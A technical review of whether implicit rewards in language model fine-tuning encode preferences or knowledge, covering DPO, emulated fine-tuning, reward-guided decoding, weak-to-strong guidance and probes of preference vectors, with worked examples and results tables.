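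Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit as separating the choice of a target distribution from its approximation. Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*) for a real language model, because the sum covers every possible text, so every practical method approximates the target, for example by training the weights or discarding unacceptable answers. A system can therefore fail because its reward is wrong or because it approximates the right target badly.

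However, this doesn't separate preferences from knowledge. The "evidence" in the formula is an assumption that the model is optimal for the reward, and Bayes' rule applies in the same way to every kind of evidence. A forecaster who sees the barometer fall also multiplies and rescales probabilities, without any change in preferences. If exp(*r*/*β*) were proportional to the chance that a reliable fact-checker would approve an answer, the tilt would make the model better informed.

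### Working backwards from two models

Taking logarithms of the tilt and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The rest is the implicit reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, puts the full expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. The unknown *Z*(*x*) cancels because both answers share it, so DPO can train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

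The algebra applies to any fine-tuned model, not only one trained on preferences, as Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. If a developer trains a generator on a chemistry textbook, or a hardware fault scrambles some of its weights, the log-ratio is a reward for which the resulting model is exactly optimal.

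An aligned model can be written as a generator and a preference as long as the aligned model and the generator have the same support, meaning they give non-zero probability to the same answers. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes that a tilt only reweights answers the generator can already give, because it multiplies their probabilities and zero times any number is zero. Language models normally give every token a non-zero probability, so two models with the same vocabulary usually meet this requirement.

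For a given generator and *β*, the reward is also identifiable up to a constant for each prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues show that this constant doesn't affect the optimal model. Armstrong and Mindermann found that behaviour alone can't determine a reward at all. The formula gives a unique answer because it assumes the planner, which means the system must have reached its policy by tilting this generator as well as possible.

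Other parts of the answer depend on convention. Doubling both the reward and *β* leaves the tuned model unchanged, so the size of a reward can't be interpreted unless *β* is known. Rewards for individual tokens are even less certain. *From r to Q* (2024) shows that a developer can add a bonus for reaching some point in a response and subtract it again later without changing any preference between finished responses. For example, token rewards of 1 and 0 could become 3 and −2. An auditor therefore can't use choices between finished responses to locate a preference at a particular word.

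The result also concerns ideal probability distributions, which real networks may not be able to represent. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that a network with a limited number of weights can represent only some of the possible rewards implicitly. Two existing models always have a log-ratio, but a developer who starts with a reward may find that no setting of the network's weights produces the matching tilt.

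Even the boundary between generator and reward can move. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, whose method adds the difference between two small models to a large generator's scores, notes that the total can be regrouped:

$$\text{large} + (\text{small tuned} - \text{small}) = \text{small tuned} + (\text{large} - \text{small})$$

Both sides describe the same system but group its terms differently. On the left, the part in brackets looks like a preference. On the right, the small tuned model is the generator, and the part in brackets is what a larger model gained from its size, including factual knowledge.

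### A preference worth log 21

A small example shows how knowledge can look like a preference. Suppose a generator answers a factual question correctly with probability 0.3, and the tuned model does so with probability 0.9. Treat all wrong answers as one, and set *β* = 1:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Tuned model | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Implicit reward | log 3 ≈ 1.10 | log(1/7) ≈ −1.95 |

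The implicit reward is higher for the correct answer by log 21, or about 3.04. Equivalently, training multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 21, from 3:7 to 9:1.

This could have happened in at least two ways. The generator might have known the right answer but often repeated a popular misconception, as people do online, until preference training discouraged it. Rafailov and colleagues write that developers want a model to know about a misconception that half of people share, but not to assert it half of the time. Alternatively, the generator might not have known the answer until the preference training data supplied it. Both cases produce the same probabilities and therefore the same implicit reward.

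The same reward also helps another generator, which gives the correct answer with probability 0.01. It raises the odds from 1:99 to 21:99, and the probability to about 0.18. If the reward only made a generator more likely to express knowledge it already had, it would not help a generator that lacked that knowledge. This generator improves because the reward is higher for the correct answer than for the others. Computing the reward involves running the tuned model, so anything that model has learned can affect the reward.

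The combined system still usually gets the question wrong, because a reward with a limited range can multiply the odds only by a limited factor. A reward can therefore contain knowledge that the system almost never displays. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every wrong one even if the tuned model hardly ever produces a correct answer. With a margin of log 21, the tuned model's chance of being correct need be no more than 21 times the generator's. If the generator succeeds once in a billion attempts, the implicit reward can rank the answers correctly by that margin while the tuned model succeeds only 21 times in a billion.

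They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of valid and invalid routes. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3 per cent of new pairs, compared with 98.0 per cent for an ordinary reward model. Yet the tuned model generated no valid routes. The log-ratio, which a developer might have labelled "preference", contained the skill of recognising valid routes.

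### Emulated fine-tuning

Although the algebra can't guarantee a clean split, trained models might still come close to one. People who build language models often suppose that pretraining supplies knowledge and that fine-tuning mostly selects from it. Mitchell and colleagues tested this with a method called emulated fine-tuning, which takes the generator from one size of model and the implicit reward from another:

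$$\log\tilde\pi(y\mid x) = \log p_{\text{large}}(y\mid x) + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{small}}(y\mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

In the paper's example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place but can't identify the right one. The large generator has the facts but might give his year of birth instead. The small models' log-ratio is higher for places than for years, so adding it to the large generator's log-probabilities produces the right city. In practice, the system adds the log-ratio one token at a time and rescales after each token, which only approximates a tilt of whole answers.

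The researchers used three model families:

| Family | Generators | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 7B and 65B | Vicuna 7B and 33B |
| Llama 2 | 7B and 70B | Llama 2 Chat 7B and 70B |
| Falcon | 7B and 180B | Falcon instruct/chat 7B and 180B |

For each family, they compared the small tuned model, the large tuned model and the two mixed systems, which paired a large generator with a small reward and a small generator with a large reward. They used 256 prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set and 256 from ELI5, a collection of questions from Reddit. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were accurate and how likely they were to satisfy a critical user.

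Larger generators mainly improved factual accuracy, and larger rewards mainly improved perceived helpfulness. On average, a large generator with a small reward achieved nearly 70 per cent of the accuracy gain from replacing the small tuned model with the large one. This is evidence for a rough division of labour, but larger generators also improved helpfulness somewhat. The missing 30 per cent or so of the accuracy gain might depend on the larger reward, or the approximation might have lost it.

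The accuracy scores are also uncertain. On 100 answers from another Falcon model, GPT-4 and human raters agreed only 61 per cent of the time about whether an answer contained a factual error. GPT-4 found errors in about half of these answers, so random guesses would have matched its judgments about 50 per cent of the time. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and agreed with GPT-4 on 77 per cent.

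A second experiment comes closer to a swap test. The team used DPO to tune one Llama 2 7B model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then mixed their implicit rewards. Changing the proportions moved the answers smoothly from one goal to the other without retraining, and using the 70B generator improved the available trade-offs. The implicit reward therefore works as an adjustable control, but the experiment didn't measure whether adjusting it changes the system's knowledge.

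Varying the size of the models also doesn't show what the rewards contain. Vicuna, for instance, learned from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, which contain facts as well as examples of how to respond. Mitchell and colleagues themselves say that the reward captures the capabilities a model gains from fine-tuning.

### Later tests

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support part of this division but also find plenty of ability in the log-ratio. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* combines Llama 3.1 8B with a tuned and an untuned copy of OLMo 2 1B, a much smaller model from a different developer. The tests were AlpacaEval 2, which compares responses to instructions, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam:

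| Test | Llama 3.1 8B alone | Tuned OLMo 2 1B alone | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On AlpacaEval, the larger generator added nothing to the small tuned model's score. On MMLU and the mathematics test, the combined system scored much higher than either of its parts. Llama alone scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing on MMLU, probably because an untuned model given no examples often fails to answer in the required form. The small models could hardly have supplied the missing knowledge, so they must have brought out knowledge that Llama already had, which fits the earlier findings. The mathematics result is harder to interpret, since the small models' log-ratio could have improved the form of the answers, the reasoning, or both.

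Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, found stronger evidence that a log-ratio can carry ability. They took pairs of models and trained Qwen3-8B with each pair's log-ratio as the reward. When the better model in the pair had come from reinforcement learning or supervised training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B's average score on eight sets of competition problems rose by 9.8 to 32.2 points. Qwen3-8B may already have had some of this ability, but a module that raises mathematics scores this much carries more than preferences.

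Four other pairs differed only in size, and they helped much less, even though the larger model in each pair was better at mathematics. The effects of size and training can both be written as log-ratios, but they aren't equally useful as rewards. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on a task changes a model in ways relevant to that task, while two models of different sizes can differ in many unrelated ways.

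Some methods use differences between a tuned model and its generator specifically to find knowledge. *TuneShift-KD* (2026) looks for prompts where the tuned model assigns high probability to its own answer and low probability to the generator's. It treats these prompts as signs of specialised knowledge from fine-tuning and uses them to train another model.

The difference can also reflect lost knowledge. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) tested tuned models on questions that the pretrained model had mastered, and found that performance fell as the models' next-token scores moved further from the pretrained model's. If a model forgets an answer and gives it less probability, the formula assigns that answer a negative reward, just as it would if the model had learned a preference against it.

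### Splitting the reward into question and preference

A natural response is to split the reward again, keeping the part that concerns preferences and leaving out the rest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, do this with a single model by running it with and without a written preference. For example, a user might ask for enjoyable ways to study mathematics and add that they dislike games. The method treats the model's log-probability for an answer without the preference text *t* as the question-related part, and the change caused by adding *t* as the preference-related part. It then scores each answer by

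$$S(y) = \log\pi(y\mid x) + \lambda\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,t)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

With *λ* = 1, this is the model's ordinary log-probability given the preference. Larger values give the preference more weight, and the researchers generally use 20.

The method works well for following preferences. On a test of explicitly stated preferences, choosing the best of 16 answers by this score raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's result from 67.0, for its single most predictable answer, to 74.1. A version that searches step by step reached 77.7. On a multiple-choice test where the model had to infer the preference, choosing the best of 16 raised accuracy from 71.5 to 78.2 per cent.

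But the proof that such a split exists doesn't show that it cleanly separates preferences from capabilities. The proof defines the preference-related reward as the difference between the two rewards, divided by a constant, so any added text would produce one. If *t* were "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the "preference" part would favour correct answers about Australia's capital. The question-related part also contains preferences, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had been through post-training before *t* was added.

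Zhang and colleagues' own mathematics test shows that preference and capability overlap, because changing what they call the preference changed how many problems the system solved. When the preference text asked the model to act as a rigorous mathematician and double-check its work, accuracy on 500 problems rose from 74.6 to 82.6 per cent. A shorter request to solve the problem step by step gave 81.8 per cent, and an unrelated instruction to be a creative fiction writer gave 74.8. They conclude that the method helps when the preference suits the task. The text was also in the prompt when the model wrote its candidate answers, so it could have improved the answers as well as the ranking.

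On the explicit-preference test, answers followed users' preferences more closely as *λ* increased, but their helpfulness scores fell. The question-related term therefore didn't maintain general quality when the preference became stronger. This doesn't prove that the two parts are entangled, since any system that chooses from a limited set of answers may have to trade one quality for another.

### What would make the reward a preference?

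An implicit reward is the reward a tuned model would be optimising for if it were a perfect optimiser that started from this generator. Calling it a preference in the ordinary sense requires assumptions beyond those in the formula.

One condition is that the reward depends on what an answer means. Someone who prefers an answer normally also prefers a faithful paraphrase of it, but implicit rewards often depend on the exact words. Razin and colleagues show that training can raise the implicit reward of one answer while leaving a paraphrase's reward unchanged or lowering it. They also trained implicit and ordinary reward models from the same six language models on the same data. The ordinary reward models were usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated answers, but the implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

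The more important assumption is that training left the system's knowledge unchanged. For preferences about style, we can state this exactly. Divide an answer *y* into its factual content *c* and its style *s*. The log-ratio then has two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi(c\mid x)}{p(c\mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi(s\mid c,x)}{p(s\mid c,x)}$$

If training doesn't change how likely the model is to assert each set of facts, the first part is zero, and the implicit reward concerns only style. Politeness training might come close to this. But many preferences that developers care about, such as refusing to explain how to build a weapon or choosing the truth over a popular misconception, change the content of answers and so don't meet this condition.

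A broader version requires the two models to have equal capabilities, even if they give different answers. To check this in the log 21 example, a developer could show the generator some well-answered examples, or briefly train it to answer other questions accurately. If its success rate on the original question rises from 0.3 to 0.9 without anyone supplying the answer, the generator already had the knowledge, and the implicit reward can reasonably count as a preference for using that knowledge. If the rate stays at 0.3, the tuned model may have learned something new, or the developer may not have found the right way to ask the generator.

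## Does a preference module still work on a different generator?

Developers often replace their generators and would like to keep the preference modules they have already trained. Whether they can depends largely on whether the module scores finished or unfinished answers. People use "reward guidance" for both, but only a score for finished answers can be defined without mentioning a generator.

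A finished essay gets the same reward whichever model wrote it, so a developer can put a new generator behind a reranker and keep the reward model. The reward model may score unfamiliar kinds of answers less accurately, but its task hasn't changed. The score for an unfinished essay, however, predicts how the essay will turn out, and that depends on which model finishes it.

### How the generator enters the value

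Suppose the goal is the tilt from the last section, *π*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)/*Z*, with the prompt left out of the notation. The tilted model's probability of starting its answer with some unfinished text *s* is the sum over all the answers that start that way:

$$\pi(s) = \sum_{y \text{ starts with } s} \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z} = \frac{p(s)}{Z}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid s)}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

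The expectation runs over the generator's own completions of *s*. The token-level value puts it on the same scale as the reward:

$$V(s) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid s)}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

Dividing the tilted probability of *s* followed by a token *z* by the tilted probability of *s* gives a rule for choosing the next token:

$$\pi(z\mid s) = p(z\mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{V(sz)-V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

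The intermediate values cancel over a whole answer because each is added at one step and subtracted at the next. The value of a finished answer is its reward, so following this rule at every token reproduces the tilt exactly.

A new generator completes *s* differently, which changes *V* even if the reward stays the same. The old values still give the right choice if they are wrong by the same amount for every candidate token, because rescaling the probabilities cancels a shared error. Otherwise, the old values favour tokens from which the old generator would have produced good answers.

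For example, let *β* = 1, with a reward of 2 for a good ending and 0 for a bad one. Two generators each start with token A or token B, with equal probability. Generator 1 ends well 90 per cent of the time after A and 10 per cent of the time after B, and generator 2 has these figures reversed. Generator 1's values are

$$V(A) = \log(0.9e^2 + 0.1) \approx 1.91, \qquad V(B) = \log(0.1e^2 + 0.9) \approx 0.49$$

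With these values, the system picks A about 80 per cent of the time. If generator 2 then finishes the answer unguided, the answer ends well 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent with no guidance at all.

| Values used to guide generator 2 | Good endings, first token guided | Good endings, every token guided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Generator 1's | 26% | 56% |
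| Generator 2's own | 74% | 88% |

Guiding the ending too helps, because the score there is the reward itself. But guiding only the ending would give 72 per cent, so using generator 1's values at the first token still lowers the result. Reranking with the reward avoids this problem. When generator 2 writes four answers, at least one ends well 94 per cent of the time, and the reranker picks it.

### Controlled decoding

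In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained scores for unfinished answers and then tried them on other generators. Their score, called the value, is the average reward over the generator's completions, without the exponential and the logarithm. Their objective weighs expected reward against drift separately at each token, and they prove that the best policy for it tilts the next-token probabilities using the value in place of the reward. In the two-generator example, this version would pick A 83 per cent of the time instead of 80, and it depends on the generator just as much.

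The value network was trained in two ways. In the first, the generator finishes many answers, and the network learns to predict the final reward from each partial answer. In the second, the network learns to make its score at each point match the average of its scores one token later, weighted by the generator's next-token probabilities. Under both methods, the scores the network learns depend on the generator's behaviour.

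The value network and the generator both started as the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family. Using the value network to guide every token worked well when the reward was answer length, but it barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness. It worked better to have the generator write several short continuations, keep the one with the highest value, and repeat. When the reward was length, choosing among six continuations at a time matched choosing the best of 50 complete answers.

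The researchers then switched to larger PaLM 2 models without retraining the value network, and its guidance performed about as well as best-of-N on the new generators. It also worked on a generator trained with DPO. A value network can therefore work on a different generator, at least within one model family. Related models probably complete many openings in similar ways. For example, an answer that begins by promising five reasons will tend to be long whichever model completes it. The comparison with best-of-N doesn't show how much better a retrained value network would have performed.

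Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that controlled decoding needs new values for every new generator. That is true of exact values, but Mudgal and colleagues' results suggest that approximate values can be good enough for a closely related generator.

A value network's estimates can become inaccurate even when the generator stays the same. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that guidance pushes the generator towards unfinished answers it rarely wrote on its own, so the value network has seen few of them. The paper's method guides the generator with the first network, collects the resulting answers, and retrains the network on them. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the guided system to the unguided one in 77.5 per cent of comparisons on multi-turn dialogue.

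### Can the generator be left out?

Scoring unfinished answers with an ordinary reward model requires no completions, so the same reward model could guide any generator, but the scores may be unreliable. Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained only on finished answers can give unfinished ones any score. For instance, it could give 0 to every unfinished answer and still rank finished answers perfectly, in which case the guidance would do nothing until the last token.

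Their remedy is to cut both answers in a preference pair short and train the reward model on the fragments, with the original label. With unlimited data, the scores give the probability that an answer starting with one fragment beats an answer starting with the other. That probability no longer depends on the generator, but it does depend on how the writers of the preference data complete their answers. If those writers finish their answers as generator 1 does, the scores will still favour A, which is the wrong choice for generator 2.

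Rashid and colleagues also work out what a system samples from when it uses these scores. If *s* has *i* − 1 tokens, then

$$\pi(z\mid s) \propto \frac{\pi_{i}(sz)}{\pi_{i-1}(s)}$$

where *πᵢ* is the policy that RLHF would ideally produce for texts cut off after *i* tokens. Both policies are tilts, so the ratio equals *p*(*z*|*s*) exp([*r*(*sz*) − *r*(*s*)]/*β*) times a constant, and *r*(*s*) is the same for every *z*. In an ordinary language model, the top and bottom of this fraction would come from a single policy, and multiplying the steps together would give that policy's probability for the whole answer. Here they come from two different RLHF policies, so the steps don't combine into one. An answer's final probability also depends on how its fragments scored along the way.

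Computing the exact next-token probabilities of a single RLHF policy would require summing over all possible completions, whose number grows exponentially with length. Rashid and colleagues accept a mismatch with that policy in return for speed. On summaries of Reddit posts written by GPT-2 Large, their method earned an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 when an ordinary reward model scored the partial summaries and 0.32 for controlled decoding. Best-of-10, which generates ten full answers and picks the one with the highest reward, earned 2.2. But best-of-10 did much better than their method on dialogue with Llama 2 7B (0.17 against −0.88) and on UltraFeedback prompts with Zephyr 7B (1.15 against 0.21), so reranking finished answers was the safer choice.

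### From small language models to large ones

A small tuned model and its untuned original can also supply values, with no separate value network. If the tuned model is an exact tilt of the original, rearranging the formula for *π*(*s*) gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{small}}(s)}{p_{\text{small}}(s)} = V_{\text{small}}(s) - \text{constant}$$

For a finished answer, this log-ratio is the implicit reward, which can be used to rank answers from any generator. For an unfinished answer, it is the small generator's value, which measures how well that generator would finish the answer. Emulated fine-tuning adds the log-ratio to a larger generator one token at a time, so it steers the larger generator toward tokens from which the small one would finish well.

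*W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the log-ratio at both stages. The large model generates many possible continuations, and the search uses the small pair's scores to choose which ones to pursue. The system then ranks the complete answers using the small pair's probabilities for each whole answer. On summarisation, this raised Llama 3 8B's average reward from 1.89 to 2.19. The final ranking can correct some errors in the partial scores, but only if the search has kept a good answer.

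Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, adapt a technique for speeding up text generation, in which a small model proposes tokens and a large one checks them. They tune the small model on preferences and leave the large one alone. The system accepts each proposed token with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p_{\text{large}}(z\mid s)}{p_{\text{small}}(z\mid s)}\right)$$

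where *p*_small is the small model before preference tuning. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution. Li and colleagues prove that the result is the ideal RLHF policy for the large model. However, the proof treats one token at a time and assumes that the same reward factor applies to both models. At an unfinished answer, that factor comes from the small model's value, so the proof covers whole answers only if the two models' values agree.

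They measured the average score from a separate reward model, with best-of-10 as the comparison for Llama and best-of-5 for the two OPT models:

| Large model | Small model | Large model alone | Best-of-N | Ordinary speculative sampling | Reward-shifted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Qwama 0.5B | 5.63 | 6.37 | 5.74 | 6.14 |
| OPT 6.7B | OPT 125M | 3.21 | 3.28 | 2.00 | 3.88 |
| OPT 13B | OPT 350M | 3.13 | 3.49 | 3.85 | 4.06 |

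The new method beat best-of-N on both OPT models, fell short of it on Llama, and was roughly three to five times faster. But ordinary speculative sampling should reproduce the large model's distribution exactly, so its scores should match the large model's. Instead, it scored 1.21 lower on OPT 6.7B and 0.72 higher on OPT 13B. The gains from guidance, between 0.51 and 0.93, are about the same size as these unexplained gaps, and they come from a single run. Preference tuning also lowered the scores of both small OPT models, from 3.55 to 3.18 and from 3.59 to 3.45, so it is unclear what they transferred to the large ones.

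*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* presents its small reward model as independent of any particular generator. When the two models have different vocabularies, the system converts the reward model's most likely tokens into the generator's vocabulary. A reward model built on TinyLLaVA 1.5B guided generators with up to 27.5 billion parameters. The paper reports gains on tests of general visual understanding and fewer invented objects.

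Two details of the method count against this independence. First, it builds its preference pairs from answers that the target model wrote. Second, it multiplies the target model's next-token probabilities by those of the small reward model, raised to a power, without dividing by the probabilities of an untuned copy of the reward model. Anything to which the reward model assigns a high probability therefore affects the answer, including factual mistakes that have nothing to do with preferences.

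### From small image models to large ones

Borrowed values have worked more consistently in image generation. A flow model starts with random noise and turns it into an image in small steps, and at each step the network outputs a velocity that specifies how the noisy image should change. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, adjust a large model's velocity using a small model from before and after preference training:

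$$v = v_{\text{large}} + w\,(v_{\text{small tuned}} - v_{\text{small}})$$

The number *w* sets the strength. They prove that the small pair's probability ratio for a noisy image is, up to a constant, the average of exp(*r*/*β*) over the finished images that the small generator associates with that noisy image. The token-level value uses the same average, but with an unfinished answer instead of a noisy image.

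Xie and colleagues say that the small generator's value can replace the large one's when the two models can produce the same images. The two-generator example shows that this condition isn't enough, because both generators can produce every answer and the borrowed values still fail. The models must also tend to finish the same noisy image in similar ways. This is more likely late in the process, when the image is almost clean and there is little left to change.

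The tests covered images and video. GenEval checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right arrangement, and HPS v2.1 predicts which images people prefer:

| Small pair and large or sibling model | Test | Tuned source model | Target alone | Target with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, Medium to Large | GenEval | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, Medium to Large | HPS v2.1 | 0.332 | 0.307 | 0.336 |
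| FLUX.1-dev to FLUX.1-Krea (same size) | HPS v2.1 | 0.346 | 0.305 | 0.331 |
| Wan-Fun video model, 1.3B to 14B | HPS v2.1 | 0.278 | 0.229 | 0.284 |

These are large gains, and in two of the four cases the guided model beat the tuned model that supplied the guidance. But all the models must use the same compressed representation of images, so the guidance can't transfer between unrelated model families. Most scores also rise and then fall as *w* increases. At high *w*, a pair trained to please people produced gaudy colours, and the pair trained on GenEval replaced scenes with plain white backgrounds.

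The small pair raised the large model's GenEval score for putting objects in the right position from 0.28 to 0.91, so it either taught the large model to follow such instructions or brought out an ability that model rarely used. Xie and colleagues describe the pair as contributing information and not capability, which is hard to accept in the sense of capability used here.

### Codes that only one generator can read

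Reward scores at least have a common unit, but a latent user code has no meaning apart from the network that decodes it. *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) trains such a code in two stages. In the first, an encoder compresses an answer into 32 numbers, and an adapter feeds them to the generator so it can reproduce the answer. In the second, a small network for each user learns which codes lead to answers that user would like. The second stage takes little compute because it never runs the generator.

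With Llama 3 8B, each new preference took about 0.6 hours of training, compared with 4.3 hours for LoRA, a common type of adapter. The quality was similar to LoRA's or slightly better. When GPT-2 continued film reviews to suit different preferences, the average win rate against reference texts rose from 52.5 to 83.3 per cent, while LoRA reached 80.8 per cent.

"Disentangling" here means that separate networks handle the preferences and the writing. The code can still contain more than preferences, including facts, because the encoder learns whatever distinguishes one answer from another.

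Changing the generator would mean repeating the first stage of training, which took 26 hours for Llama 3 8B. The users' networks would also need retraining, because a new encoder and adapter would change what the 32 numbers mean. Even if the new encoder captured exactly the same differences between answers, it might arrange them along other axes. The method assumes that the codes follow a standard Gaussian distribution before personalisation, and that distribution stays the same when rotated. This is also why the rotated pair was undetectable in the knowledge and preference example.

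### Preferences in plain language

Written text avoids this problem because any language model can read it. In *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one language model reads a few of a user's past choices and writes a short summary of the user's preferences. A generator then receives the summary along with each prompt. For a user simulated as a child, the summary asked for "child-centric language and simple definitions".

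The summariser is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with reinforcement learning. Its reward depends on how well each summary helps a fixed generator favour the answers the user preferred. On ELIX, a set of scientific explanations for five levels of education, the trained model's summaries averaged 53 tokens, while the users' raw choices took up 3,175.

Chen and colleagues gave the summaries to eight other generators without retraining anything. GPT-4o saw a description of each user and judged whether the personalised answer suited that user better than the same generator's ordinary answer. These are the win rates on ELIX, in per cent, with margins of error of about five to seven points:

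| Generator | Raw choices | Summary before training | Summary after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 67.3 | 61.1 | 81.2 |
| Mistral Large | 72.2 | 67.2 | 81.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.4 | 74.5 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.2 | 18.8 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 56.1 | 48.6 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 59.0 | 48.3 | 59.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.4 | 60.0 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.4 | 67.9 | 76.5 |

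The summaries helped every generator, and the average win rate was even higher on a set of media reviews, at 79.9 per cent. On role-play with complex characters it was only 52.6 per cent, and the results varied a lot between generators. Chen and colleagues say this is because eight past choices on unrelated topics reveal little about a person.

Brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers told the untrained summariser to be brief, the win rate on the original generator stayed at about 47 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the trained summariser.

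### What a summary leaves out

Some information seems to get lost in the summary. The smallest Llama model did badly with thousands of tokens of raw choices and much better with the summary, but DeepSeek-R1 did better with the raw choices. The difference for DeepSeek-R1 is within the margins of error, but it fits Chen and colleagues' concern that training a summariser with a weak generator doesn't teach it to include details that only a stronger generator could use.

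In the same study, when the generator was also trained to use the language summaries, they had higher win rates than three latent-code methods on all three data sets, although the lead on role-play (70.1 against 65.3 per cent) was within the margins of error. But these tests favour language, because the judge worked from a written description of each user, so a preference that nobody can describe would not have counted. People may recognise a rhythm they like in prose without being able to explain it, and few could say exactly how much detail they would give up for a shorter answer. A latent code, which is a list of numbers, could in principle record such preferences.

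The win rates also don't show whether two generators respond to a summary alike, because they compare each generator only with itself. Given a request for simple definitions, one model might shorten its sentences and another might leave out the mathematics, and both could beat their ordinary answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective doesn't prevent summaries from being tailored to the generator used in training. They found that 99.8 per cent of the tokens were common English words, which rules out gibberish but not ordinary phrases that happen to have a particular effect on one model.

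A more direct test would give several generators the same summary and the same pairs of answers, and count how often they favour the same answer. Some disagreement seems likely even if the summary is perfectly clear. Whether a definition is simple for a child depends on what children know, and the summary leaves that to the generator. A new generator with different assumptions about what children know would act on different preferences, even with the same module.

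## Are preferences stored apart from abilities inside a trained network?

Even a preference written in plain English has no effect until a generator turns it into choices. Several studies have looked inside language models for the preferences behind those choices, and people often confuse three kinds of finding. A preference is readable if a researcher can predict it from the network's activations. It is steerable if pushing the activations in some direction changes it. It is detachable if removing some of the network's parts removes the preference and damages nothing else.

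A preference is stored apart from a network's abilities only if it can be removed without changing them. Being able to read a preference from part of a network doesn't show that altering that part would change the preference, just as a speedometer needle shows a car's speed but pushing it won't slow the car. Even if altering a part does change the preference, the preference may not be stored there, since a brake pedal slows a car without storing its speed.

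### Reading a preference

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered two models pairs of tasks and let each model choose which one to complete. The models were Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, and the 6,000 tasks ranged from everyday chat requests to competition mathematics and harmful requests. From the choices, the researchers fitted a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more readily the model picks it. They then trained a linear probe, which predicts the utility from a weighted sum of the activations **x** at the end of the request:

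$$\hat{\mu} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$$

The list of weights **w** is called the preference vector. On new tasks, the probe's predicted utilities had a correlation with the measured utilities of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When a whole topic was left out of training, the correlations on that topic were still 0.83 and 0.87.

A probe could do this well just by recognising the kinds of task a model tends to pick. To check, the researchers trained similar probes on a separate text-embedding model, which represents a task's content but has no access to how Gemma or Qwen responds to it. These probes were less accurate for both models. The researchers also changed the preferences while keeping the tasks the same. When they told a model that it adored or hated cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese shifted in line with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95.

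The probe also worked when the models played other characters. Gemma's utilities as an "evil" character correlated at −0.15 with its utilities as the ordinary assistant, but the assistant's probe still predicted the evil character's utilities with a weak positive correlation of 0.24. The probe usually scored harmless responses above harmful ones, and this ranking reversed when Gemma played the evil character. The text-embedding probe's ranking did not reverse. In Qwen, the gap between the probe's scores for harmless and harmful responses narrowed but did not reverse.

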